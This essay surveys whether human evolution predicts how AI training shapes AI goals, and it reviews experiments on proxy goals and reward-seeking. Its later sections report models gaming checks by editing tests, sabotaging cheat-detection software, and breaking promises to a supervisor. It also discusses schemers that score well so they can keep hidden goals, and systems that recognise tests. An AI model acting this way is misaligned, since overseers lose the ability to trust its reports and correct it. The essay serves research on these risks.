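In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the difference between genomes and gradient descent makes them more pessimistic. They think people evolved real friendship partly because a genome is too small to contain a complete guide to faking it. Gradient descent can store enormous numbers of conversational patterns, so an AI could learn to sound friendly without being friendly. They compare this to predicting what drunk people will say without getting drunk. They also recommend care with biological analogies in general.

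### Three strengths of the conclusion

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that the book does not lay out its premises clearly. With the earlier versions taken into account, the argument can run like this:

1. Natural selection favored genes according to their effect on inclusive fitness.
2. The people it produced want other things, which used to go along with fitness.
3. When people gained new knowledge and technology, pursuing what they wanted stopped spreading their genes as well as it could have.
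4. Training shapes an AI in a similar way, by the results of its behavior and without direct control over its goals.
5. The goals of a trained AI therefore differ from its training objective, and the difference will matter once the AI is much more capable or its circumstances change.
6. A superintelligent AI could bring about whatever it wanted, and a world arranged to suit its goals would contain almost nothing that people value.

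The sixth premise has little to do with evolution. It follows the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's reconstruction of the book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, though Carlsmith doubts the conclusion. Authors differ most on the fifth premise, because it can mean that the goals can differ, that they probably will, or that they will differ in ways nobody can predict.

Hubinger and colleagues firmly hold only that the goals can differ. The single example of humans is enough to show this, because evolution selected for fitness and produced a creature that plans toward other things. Training doesn't need to closely resemble evolution, since the claim is only about what is possible. The red-door example supports the same claim without any biology.

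Soares argued in 2022 that, by default, an AI's goals will differ from its training objective, and Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to think this likely under certain conditions. The single example of human evolution is not enough to support this claim. The argument also needs a biological explanation of why selection produced proxies, and that explanation has to apply to AI training. The reasons covered so far are that effects on fitness take generations to appear, that our ancestors had no concept of a gene, that a genome cannot easily connect a desire to a learned concept, and that a stronger wish for descendants would have added little to fitness before couples limited births. Each might apply to only some AI systems. More examples from other species would help only a little, because every animal evolved under nearly the same limits.

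Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest claim in their book, where they call the preferences of a mature AI "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned" with ours. Evolution would support the part about prediction only if biologists showed that someone who knew ancestral conditions well could not have predicted what people or animals would want in new conditions.

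The evidence is mixed on whether evolved preferences can be predicted. Newly hatched gulls' preference for white stripes would have been very hard to predict, since no large gull has them on its bill. But anyone who knew that humans evolved to like the taste of ripe fruit could have guessed that they would like even a sweetener without calories. A preference for eggs somewhat larger than normal also follows from a simple model of attraction and reluctance.

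The evidence from biology also cannot show that the results would be very bad for people. It shows that human beings have fewer descendants than they could, which is bad only by the standard of fitness. Concluding that AI would cause human extinction requires further assumptions about how powerful the AI is and how closely its goals would have to match ours. Carlsmith points out that one can assume less about the goals by assuming that the match would have to be closer. If a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would be disastrous, the argument would not need those goals to be strange.

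In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a preference for novelty. It might work out the best possible day and make everyone repeat it forever. They do not think an AI is likely to come that close to human values.

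## The case that human evolution says little about AI

Several people who think AI researchers should stop arguing from human evolution are still worried about AI. They accept that a trained system could end up with bad goals, but deny that human evolution is good evidence for it. Some say that fitness was never a target, or that humans have been very successful by that measure. Others say that natural selection and AI training act on different things, or that engineers have tools that have no counterpart in natural selection.

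### Was fitness ever the target?

The argument from human evolution to AI usually starts with the claim that evolution optimized humans for inclusive fitness. The writer Kaj Sotala rejects this claim in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), which has the alternative title *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*.

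Sotala imagines breeding moths for a light color, which depends on one gene with a light and a dark allele. Of his 100 moths, 36 have two light alleles, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark ones. He breeds all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third, because those moths look light enough to him. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the 120 light alleles he started with become 5,400, and the 80 dark ones become 2,600. The light allele's fitness is therefore 45, and the dark allele's is 32.5.

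These numbers measure how strongly he favored light moths. It would be odd to say he was breeding for fitness, because whatever color he preferred would have had the highest fitness. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting, by eating the moths they can see.

Natural selection can also reverse which traits it favors. Some bacteria make a toxin along with an antidote, which gives them an advantage while their neighbors have no defense. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote take over. Then making the antidote wastes energy too, and when few bacteria still make it, the toxin becomes useful again. By contrast, engineers who train a program to classify pictures reward the same thing throughout. Sotala concludes that an AI should be more likely than an animal to end up doing what its training selected for.

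Sotala also denies that people have abandoned what selection favored. Selection left them with several desires, including for sex, for children and for looking after children, and they have always weighed these against other things. People also limited their families before modern contraceptives. He quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, generally have smaller families than farmers, whose children can work. Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is now returning people to the habits of foragers.

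The infanticide figures are good evidence that some people chose the size of their families long before the pill, but weaker evidence that modern couples do what selection shaped them to do. A forager who tried to carry two small children might have lost both, so killing one could increase the number who survived. But the Swedish parents in the Uppsala study could have raised a third child safely, and doing so would have given them more descendants.

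Yudkowsky and Soares allow that people may want to pass on some of their traits, but deny that people care about genes specifically. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 essay, argues in reply that spreading genes means passing on traits. An animal could easily multiply its DNA by keeping extra copies of its genome in every cell, but this would not raise its fitness, which depends on how many later individuals carry its traits. By this standard, people who want others like themselves to exist want roughly what selection favored.

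This weakens one of Soares's tests. If children ran on silicon but kept the traits they had inherited, their parents' continued love would not show indifference to fitness in this sense. But adoption and the need to pay sperm donors still suggest that few people strongly want more people like themselves to exist.

The AI researcher Leo Gao replied to Sotala in a comment on the essay. He accepted most of the biology but didn't think it affected the argument, because AI training can have a moving target too. For example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo might earn rewards for a tactic that beats weak opponents, but only until the versions it plays against learn to defend against it. Gao also thought that cause and effect in Sotala's moth breeder example differ from those in nature. The breeder picks a color, and his choice determines which moths are fit. In nature the environment changes, and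 whichever color helps moths survive and reproduce becomes common. The criterion of survival and reproduction stays the same throughout, so it is reasonable to call it the target.

Sotala answered that AlphaGo's trainers never began to reward it for losing, whereas selection favored bacteria first for making a toxin and then for not making it. Gao's argument is stronger here, because the toxin is a means of leaving more descendants, like a tactic in Go, and selection favors whichever bacteria leave the most descendants at every stage of the cycle.

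The exchange led Sotala to separate two claims. He accepts that a behavior continues after its consequences change, so a trained AI may stray from its intended purpose by some unknown amount. But he rejects the claim that human evolution gives strong reason to expect an AI to stray until its behavior is unrecognizable.

Gao replied that the modest claim was all he needed, because some drives do not specify a particular action. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are very old, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only recently. An AI's drives could likewise stay the same while its actions changed completely. Sotala thought that people from the distant past would understand why we wanted to end a disease. He wrote that if an AI's goals carried over to new conditions in that way, we would generally be happy with the result.

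### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, agrees that most people don't consciously aim at fitness but thinks this makes no difference. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he argues that only the fitness score matters, and that humans are close to a record high. He estimates that our species has done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. The disaster that people fear from AI corresponds to extinction, a score of zero.

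If intelligence usually cut the link between behavior and reproduction, Cannell would expect archaeologists to find the ruins of other clever species that had stopped reproducing, but they have found none. He believes selection gave people many overlapping safeguards, each of which can fail in some individuals without harming the species. If they all began to fail, the genes of people who consciously want many descendants would spread.

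Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, takes a similar view in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, where she calls humans "weirdly aligned with natural selection" in a broad sense. One reader objected that this suggests AI will be good at surviving, not that it will do what its makers want.

The absence of ruins is weak evidence because, as far as anyone knows, humans are the only species on Earth to have built a technological civilization. Human birth rates also began their long decline only a few generations ago.

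Cannell's critics also dispute his score. Selection favors genes that become more common relative to the alternatives, whatever happens to the total population. One critic, who writes as TekhneMakre, imagined a gene that helps its carriers reproduce, but each copy makes the whole species reproduce a little less. Suppose individuals without the gene have 1.2 − 0.4p offspring each, where p is the share of the population that carries it, and carriers always have 10 percent more. While the gene is rare, the population grows by about 20 percent a generation. The gene still spreads to everyone. Each individual then has 0.88 offspring, and the population shrinks.

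Selection can therefore shrink a species' population, and a large population does not show that its members do what selection favors. A couple who could raise four children but stop at two fall well short by the relative measure. Cannell replied that selection also acts on larger groups, which would work against a gene like this one. His critics answered that selection among individuals of the same species is far stronger, as most biologists think.

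Whichever measure is right, Cannell has a point about AI. People care whether the future goes well for them, and an AI with the wrong motives might still produce a good future. But we cannot infer from the present number of humans what people would do with much more power. Until now, having a child of one's own has required passing on one's genes, so nobody has had to choose between the two.

During a written debate between Cannell and TekhneMakre, a reader asked whether it would count as success if a single superintelligent AI cared about human welfare only as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having as many descendants as possible. Cannell said that his comparison with human evolution breaks down if one AI suddenly takes over the world, which would be like one medieval person conquering the world by magic. He gave odds of 50 to 90 percent that the world this person made would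 still score reasonably well on fitness. By that comparison, the chance of failure is 10 to 50 percent, which he called high.

Cannell expects power to be spread among many AIs instead, so that their errors average out. Suppose each AI pushes the world toward human welfare with strength 0.05 and toward some random goal of its own with strength 1. If the random goals are unrelated, the combined push toward welfare grows in proportion to the number of AIs, while the combined random push grows only in proportion to its square root. With 100 AIs, the push toward welfare is 5 and the random push is 10. With 10,000 AIs, they are 500 and 100, so the push toward welfare is five times as strong.

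The result depends on the random goals being unrelated. Copies of a single system have the same errors, and companies that train on similar data by similar methods may well produce systems with similar errors. Adding more AIs would then cancel very little of the error.

### Selection built a learner

Many critics think the comparison matches up the wrong things. Steven Byrnes makes this case in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with something like the general abilities of people. In the usual comparison, gradient descent corresponds to natural selection and the trained network to the human brain. Byrnes proposes a different one:

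| People | AI |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running the system |
| Learning during life | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained system |

Natural selection does not appear in the table because the engineers who write the code have taken its place. Byrnes argues that engineers will keep writing it, since learning methods are poorly suited to automated search. Automated search works well for programs that take little computation to run and are too complicated for anyone to write, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning methods, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles, and a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. A search would need a great many runs.

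Byrnes also expected an AGI to learn continually as it works, as people do. This fits current chatbots poorly, since their weights normally stay fixed while they answer. The table does not depend on the forecast, because gradient descent still sets those weights directly.

Quintin Pope argues that selection acted on a genome that builds a brain and its rewards, not on values, which the brain learns from experience. If Turner is right, the genome cannot directly connect a reward to a learned concept. Gradient descent, by contrast, can adjust every weight in a network. In 2022 Pope estimated that about 60 percent of our evidence on how goals arise from training should come from how people learn and about 4 percent from evolution. The rest would come from other fields, including experiments on AI, and he later gave those experiments much more weight.

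Pope develops the point in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Ancestral and modern people had different upbringings, so they are more like two AI systems trained on different data, and it is unsurprising that they behave differently. The argument from evolution instead treats them as one system that was trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern world.

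This is a strong objection, but some people lived under both sets of conditions. American women who were already adults in 1960 had grown up without the pill, and many of them were using it within a few years.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* also argues that human learning is the closer parallel, and that such learning is predictable. For example, people who grow up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will nearly always come to condemn it. This is a fair example for values that a whole society shares, but it works less well for differences within a society, where the twin studies suggest that genes usually matter more than upbringing. Networks have no genes, but engineers may still have to deal with how a network's design makes some things easier to learn than others.

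Pope rejects the comparison for abilities as well as goals. Most animals pass on their genes but almost nothing they learn, while culture let people pass on some of what they had learned. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it would accumulate knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as selection does.

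On Pope's account, human abilities took off because almost everything that brains learned had previously been lost, and AI companies do not train their systems in a way that discards most of what they learn. He compares warning them about a repeat to warning carmakers about a rival whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps. He still thinks AI could improve very quickly, for example by helping with AI research, but not that human evolution is a reason to expect it.

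Some readers later wondered whether AI systems that reason at length before answering had brought back the arrangement Pope ruled out, in which a fast learner runs unsupervised inside a slow one. One answer is that engineers can train on the reasoning as well as the result, whereas natural selection could not encode a person's experiences in the genome. An AI also begins each problem with everything it learned in training, while a baby has to learn almost everything from scratch.

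### People do not maximize reward either

If learning within a lifetime is the right comparison, that comparison does not show that a system will adopt its training objective as a goal. Pope gives the example of a button that would maximize reward in the brain but kill a beloved family member. Most people would refuse to press it. Reward helped teach them to love that person, and they act on that love instead of seeking the reward.

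Byrnes has made a similar point with an imaginary designer named Ev, who creates humans on the savanna 100,000 years ago. She wants them to have high inclusive fitness, so she gives them a powerful ability to learn, an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. Each choice is sensible, and she tests her humans on the savanna before leaving them alone. Their descendants invent cola and explore video games instead of their surroundings. Some also take drugs to weaken the hunger she gave them. Although Ev chose the rewards deliberately, she would not have foreseen much of this.

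The closer comparison still supports the claim that a system's goals can differ from its training objective, but it suggests that they differ in another way. People's values are usually clearly related to what they found rewarding, and we can study billions of lives but only one evolutionary history. Pope thinks someone who grew up loving dogs would be very unlikely to wipe dogs out after becoming enormously powerful.

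A system that does not pursue reward might also be what its makers want. An AI that had learned to care about giving honest answers might refuse to tamper with its own score, as most people would refuse to press Pope's button. The danger is that training might instead teach it to care about some other feature of the rewarded situations that nobody noticed. Its makers would then have to find out which features it had learned to value, because they could not infer this from the training objective alone.

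One reader drew a less hopeful lesson from the same facts. Selection may have given people desires for food and sex because those were easy enough to instill and worked well enough. There were also an enormous number of attempts, and each failure did little harm. Engineers may need to instill something harder in AI, with fewer chances to get it wrong.

### What engineers can do that selection could not

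In a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Will MacAskill called evolution a fine way to give laypeople the gist of AI training but a bad guide to how hard alignment is. He argued that selection had no goal of producing creatures that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar conditions, whereas engineers will be trying to do the equivalent with AI. They can observe a system in a very wide range of situations, including some designed to bring out bad behavior, and can partly examine what happens inside its network. They can also shape an individual system throughout training, while selection worked by filtering randomly varying genomes. And they can train against a general desire for power or growth, which selection tended to favor.

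MacAskill did not conclude that AI is safe. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, he recalled putting the risk at 1 to 10 percent, depending on what one counts. He objects to the book's claims that disaster is nearly certain and that only a global halt can prevent it.

The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen replied that MacAskill had misread the book's fourth chapter. He said the chapter uses evolution and a series of examples from AI only to show that the path from training to preferences is complicated and that nobody understands it well. The pessimistic conclusion also depends on some complications being hard to detect, some being hard to fix, and others appearing only after an AI has thought for a long time, reconsidered its own goals or built new AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares write that their conclusion would be much milder if every complication showed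 up early and had an easy solution.

Gillen concedes that one could read MacAskill's list as an answer to the premises about detecting and fixing problems, but he thinks it fails because the odd behavior of current AI systems is evidence that the available methods don't work well enough. He adds that MacAskill ignored the complications that appear late, which the conclusion depends on most. A critic of Gillen doubted that the book separates these steps as sharply as he does, and thought few readers would interpret the argument his way.

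Gillen's version is the stronger argument, whether or not it is exactly what the book says, and it depends only slightly on evolution. The remaining disagreement is about whether engineers can find hidden problems in time.

Engineers can't test an AI by giving it real power over the world, and a sufficiently capable system may recognize a staged opportunity as a test. One participant in the discussion compared this with testing how someone would behave as emperor of the galaxy, when no subject would believe the scenario. Engineers could extend an AI's powers in small steps, but the same writer likened that to testing a rebellious general by giving him one battalion at a time, since he might behave perfectly until he had enough battalions to rebel.

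The comparison assumes that the general is already disloyal. If a system's goals are only slightly off, small steps may well reveal the problem while it is still easy to correct. MacAskill's tools are therefore more useful against honest errors than against an AI that hides its goals.

### Does the human case add anything?

Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, accepted that training leaves open how a system will behave in unfamiliar situations, but he thought the fact that people care about things besides their genes gives no further reason for concern. He would probably have been more worried about AI if people had turned out to care only about their genes. A plausible reason is that selection would then have turned genetic success into a single, all-consuming goal.

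Garfinkel suggested looking at how particular values carried over from ancestral to modern conditions. Ancestors who killed at random often died for it or became outcasts, although violence was sometimes advantageous. By high estimates, our ancestors killed an average of about 0.25 people each. Most people now find it very hard to kill anyone, so this reluctance has largely survived. But it sometimes gives way when the incentives are strong, a few people have very little of it, and it seems weaker for methods that our ancestors lacked, such as drone strikes. He gave human evolution a grade of B-minus as a precedent for training AI not to murder.

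The reply he received was that even this was too generous unless AI systems face the sorts of situations our ancestors did. The reply also explained why the general point does not depend on evolution. An AI that learns to answer truthfully whenever people can check might be truthful, or might lie whenever they can't, just as the system in the maze might want doors or red things. Someone who understands this learns little more from the human case, except that the simplest goal that fits is not necessarily the intended one.

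A good comparison should also predict things that people did not already expect. One critic pointed out that the study of brains has inspired several features of neural networks, but couldn't think of any inspired by the study of evolution. Defenders listed parallels, for example, that a network trained on a new task often loses its skill at an old one, much as species lose organs they no longer use. The critic answered that such parallels are easy to find once the facts are known.

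*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares evidence from human evolution to a statistic about past wars. Knowing that most wars cause fewer than a million casualties helps people guess the toll of the next war, but it is nearly useless for a war already under way, when they can gather reports from the battlefield. The essay suggests that evolution may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, when there was little else to go on, but that researchers can now study trained systems directly.

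### How far each objection reaches

None of these objections refutes the claim that a system's goals can differ from its training objective. Sotala and *The Evolution Argument Sucks* both accept the claim, and the person who refuses to press Pope's button is another example of such a difference.

The claim that an AI's goals will probably differ from its training objective is weakened most by the point that selection built a learner. The claim depends on the reasons selection installed proxies also applying to AI, and several of them do not. Gradient descent does not work through a genome, and an AI can learn about its objective from its training data, as Hubinger and colleagues noted. Training also often gives immediate feedback, although a long task may earn a single score at the end.

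One reason humans did not evolve to be fitness-maximizers does apply to AI. A stronger wish for descendants would have added little to our ancestors' fitness, and wanting what its makers intended may likewise add nothing to an AI's score.

MacAskill objects to the book's strongest claim, that a mature AI's preferences will be practically impossible to predict and almost certainly at odds with ours. Cannell's population figures concern the further claim that imperfect goals lead to disaster. They show that a species can multiply while most of its members want other things, but they come from a world in which no single member could remake the world. If Gillen reads the book correctly, its strongest claim depends on problems that stay hidden until an AI is very capable, and the history of human desires provides almost no evidence about those problems.

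## What training does to the goals of AI systems

Researchers can study the goals of AI systems more directly than the desires of human ancestors. They can train a system, change its surroundings and watch what it does, or compare copies from different stages of its training. Much as evolutionary psychologists did with animals, they ask whether a trained system follows habits and pursues proxies that earned high scores in training, or aims at a high score as such, which is known as reward-seeking.

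### Running past the coin

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through levels to reach a coin. The program trained on many randomly generated levels, and its only reward came from reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as well as before.

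While the coin was at the end of the level, a program that ran right would have earned the same score as one that looked for coins, as with the systems that Hubinger and colleagues imagined in a maze of red doors. The program did much better after the researchers moved the coin in only a few percent of the training levels.

In another of their games, the program earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest took one key. Keys were scarce during training, so it made sense to collect every one. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the program kept collecting them long after it had enough for all the chests, much as people keep eating sugar even though it is no longer scarce.

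Brown and Young (2026) studied such effects on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained programs on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features, those that stand out, strongly influenced how the programs behaved there.

These experiments show that training can produce a proxy goal. They are much weaker evidence about systems that understand how their training works, because a program that sees only a game screen cannot learn that anyone is scoring it.

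### Many goals for one training run

Language models can learn about how they are scored, which makes many more goals possible for them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), describes which goals training can be expected to favor. They treat a system's behavior as the result of many "cognitive patterns," computations that push the system toward certain actions. For example, one pattern might make a robot grab whatever looks like trash in the middle of its view. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to reward. Mallen and Shlegeris define a pattern's fitness as the degree to which it causes itself to keep influencing the system, including after release.

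One example is a coding assistant rewarded for the number of tests its program passes plus a rating from an automatic grader. Suppose one in ten tests is faulty and accepts only a wrong answer. A system that aims to write correct code will pass nine of every ten tests, while one that aims to pass tests will pass all ten. Pursuing the goal its developers intended therefore does not earn the highest score.

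Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that could reach the highest score:

- **Fitness-seeking.** The system wants reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected.
- **Scheming.** The system wants something else in the long run, such as a world full of paperclips, and scores well so that developers will release it with that goal intact. This is the deceptive alignment that Hubinger and colleagues described.
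- **A patchwork of proxies.** The system wants to pass tests when there are tests, to sound agreeable when something rates its tone, and so on. Together these desires cover every situation in training.

An animal that pursues various proxies for fitness is an adaptation-executer. An AI system whose goal is reward is closer to a fitness-maximizer, although reward isn't quite the same as fitness, because developers also test systems and decide which ones to keep.

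A system that seeks reward for its own sake, a schemer that seeks reward to serve a long-term goal, and a system with a mix of proxy goals and habits would all behave alike in training, so reward alone doesn't determine which one emerges. Mallen and Shlegeris consider other influences. A single goal that applies everywhere may take less of the network to represent than a long list of proxies, and it helps in situations for which the system has no habit. But habits are faster, since the system doesn't have to work out what leads to reward. Schemers could have many different long-term goals, so there are more ways for a system to be one. However, a schemer that never gets to act on its real goal during training might gradually lose it.

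These considerations favor different goals, and nobody knows how much weight each deserves, so the model is better at listing possible goals than at predicting which one a system will have. It also doesn't require systems to reach the highest score. Many current AI systems probably finish training without cheating in ways that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. Selection on animals has the same limit, since it can favor only variants that exist.

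### Goals close to selection

Mallen explored the first category further in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026). A classic reward-seeker wants as much reward as possible in the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a score. Other systems could score just as well by wanting something slightly different. For example, reinforcement learning usually strengthens each action according to its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

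Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1, or exactly 1 if later rewards count in full. Suppose the last action in an episode can earn one extra point by canceling two points that an earlier action would have received. A system whose goal was reward for the whole episode would not take that action, because the total would fall by one, but a system whose goal was only the return on its current action would. If all the reward comes at the end, as is standard for language models, the two systems behave the same way.

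A third kind of system wants to keep influencing how the AI behaves after release, even if this means getting less reward now. Mallen suggests that developers could distinguish it from an ordinary reward-seeker by truthfully offering a system control over its own training inside an isolated computer. An ordinary reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum and not care that the developers will then retrain it, while an influence-seeker should decline because retraining would remove it. If developers trained away every system that took the offer, they might be left with influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to detect and probably more dangerous. The test also works only if the system believes the offer, which it may have good reason to doubt.

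### Teaching o3 what its grader wanted

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in a real system by changing what it believed about its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, and checking whether its behavior changed too. The study was a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research.

The researchers trained the system on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, because describing the grader in a prompt might have led it to treat the situation as a test. Most of the documents were about trivial points of programming style. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewarded double quotation marks and the company's leaders wanted single ones. Another set reversed these preferences. The documents never described an AI following either preference, so the system could not copy that behavior from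 them.

The method needed two conflicting preferences because an earlier version, which described only one, had failed. In that version, a system trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leaders would want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

If R is the share of programs that use a feature f, such as double quotation marks, then the measure of reward-seeking is

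Δ = logit R(grader wants f, users don't) − logit R(users want f, grader doesn't)

where logit R is ln(R/(1 − R)), the logarithm of the odds. A positive Δ means that the system sides with the grader. The researchers also put the grader against OpenAI's leaders and against fictional European laws, and compared these other authorities with each other.

The researchers first tried the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that they had trained to please a particular authority. The method usually identified the right authority. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. The original model had already favored the grader, and the researchers thought the new training had been too weak to overcome this.

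They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. They used 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features of programming style and two directions. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly, whichever authority the grader was competing with. The balance between the other authorities changed much less, though it should have shifted too if later versions had merely been better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on short programming tasks, but smaller and less certain on two of the other main tests.

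Another experiment tested honesty. The system had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its assignment only with that tool. Some documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and others described the reverse. The table shows how often the system broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
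|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Under the first belief, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high for the early version and about 68 times as high for the late one. The late version was already breaking its promise nearly 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents mainly made it honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A second test, which tempted the system to falsify reports, had similar results.

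This is good evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it thought would earn a high score. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because all four versions came from one training run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. The versions also had not received the safety training that companies normally give a system before releasing it.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a small replication, did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after a similar kind of reinforcement learning. The different result might come from how the two models were trained. It might also come from the method, since Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times to get reliable results and warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

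### When cheating earns the reward

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks where they could earn reward by editing the tests instead of writing working programs. Both learned to do so. This behavior, called reward hacking, doesn't require reward-seeking, because a system might learn one trick without any interest in scores. But the two models also responded more strongly to documents about the grader's taste in programming style, which had nothing to do with the trick. On one feature of style, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

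In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that cheating can also lead to much worse behavior. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks that Anthropic knew were vulnerable to cheating. Around the time the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the software 12 percent of the time. Safety training based on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools.

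The researchers then told the model in the task instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat almost every time it could, but its other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

The model cheated and earned reward both with permission and against instructions, but it learned something different about when cheating is appropriate. One plausible explanation is that cheating against instructions strengthens whatever tendencies the model associates with dishonesty, while cheating with permission is a way of following instructions. Natural selection has no equivalent, because an animal cannot be told why a behavior is being favored.

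Changing the description may not remove the unwanted goal. Puria argues in *Puria's Shortform* (2026) that the permission might strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to situations that resemble the training, so the model would look well behaved in most tests. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Jan Dubiński and others, which found that common remedies of this kind can hide misbehavior until particular triggers appear.

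### Selection equations for trained systems

Researchers have started to use equations from evolutionary biology to predict which behaviors will spread during training. One is the Price equation, which Grafen used in his defense of the phenotypic gambit. If every answer passes on its traits unchanged, the average level z̄ of a trait changes in one round by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where w is how strongly training favors an answer, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far w and z rise and fall together. Suppose that 20 percent of a system's answers contain flattery, and that training gives them a weight of 1.2 compared with 1 for the others. The average weight is 1.04 and the covariance is 0.032, so flattery rises by about 0.031, from 20 to 23 percent of answers.

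The Price equation applies even if flattery does not cause the higher scores. Flattering answers might just tend to be more thorough. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates a small system that is rewarded for the quality of its actions, which also have a trait correlated with quality. Traits became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the Price equation closely matched these changes. Something similar happened to the dark coats of the Soay sheep.

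*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how competing types spread, to predict how reinforcement learning changes the frequency of a behavior. The equation's inputs are how common the behavior is before training and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. The behavior's log-odds rise according to this advantage, much as an allele's do when natural selection favors it. After the developers fitted one constant to a single training run, the method predicted gains in reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. It also predicted whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common under different rewards.

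*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

The variety of training may affect which traits spread. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a system has 100 rounds of training, divided equally among several kinds of task, and uses strategies in proportion to their weights. Each time a strategy earns reward, its weight grows by a factor of about 1.105. At the start, each habit suited to one kind of task is 1,000 times as common as the general strategy of working out what the grader will reward. A habit grows only when its kind of task comes up, while the general strategy grows in every round, so the general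 strategy gains more on each habit when there are more kinds of task.

| Kinds of task | Growth of each habit | Growth of general strategy | More common on each task afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000-fold | 22,000-fold | Habit, by 1,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 150-fold | 22,000-fold | Habit, by about 7 to 1 |
| 4 | 12-fold | 22,000-fold | General strategy, by about 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.7-fold | 22,000-fold | General strategy, by about 8 to 1 |

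In the model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

The argument also applies to trying to do what the user asked, which works on many kinds of task and probably starts out far more common than reward-seeking. If graders rewarded only what users wanted, the two would do equally well. Reward-seeking does better where graders make mistakes, as with the faulty test that accepts only a wrong answer. A variety of training tasks should therefore be most dangerous when many of them reward something other than what the developers intended.

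### Knowing about the score

An AI can know far more about its training objective than ancestral humans could know about fitness. Language models first learn from large amounts of text, some of which explains reinforcement learning, graders and the tests that AI companies use, so they can have the concept of a score before they are rewarded for getting one. During reinforcement learning, they receive feedback at the end of each episode, whereas the effects of an animal's choices on its fitness emerge too late for the animal to learn from them.

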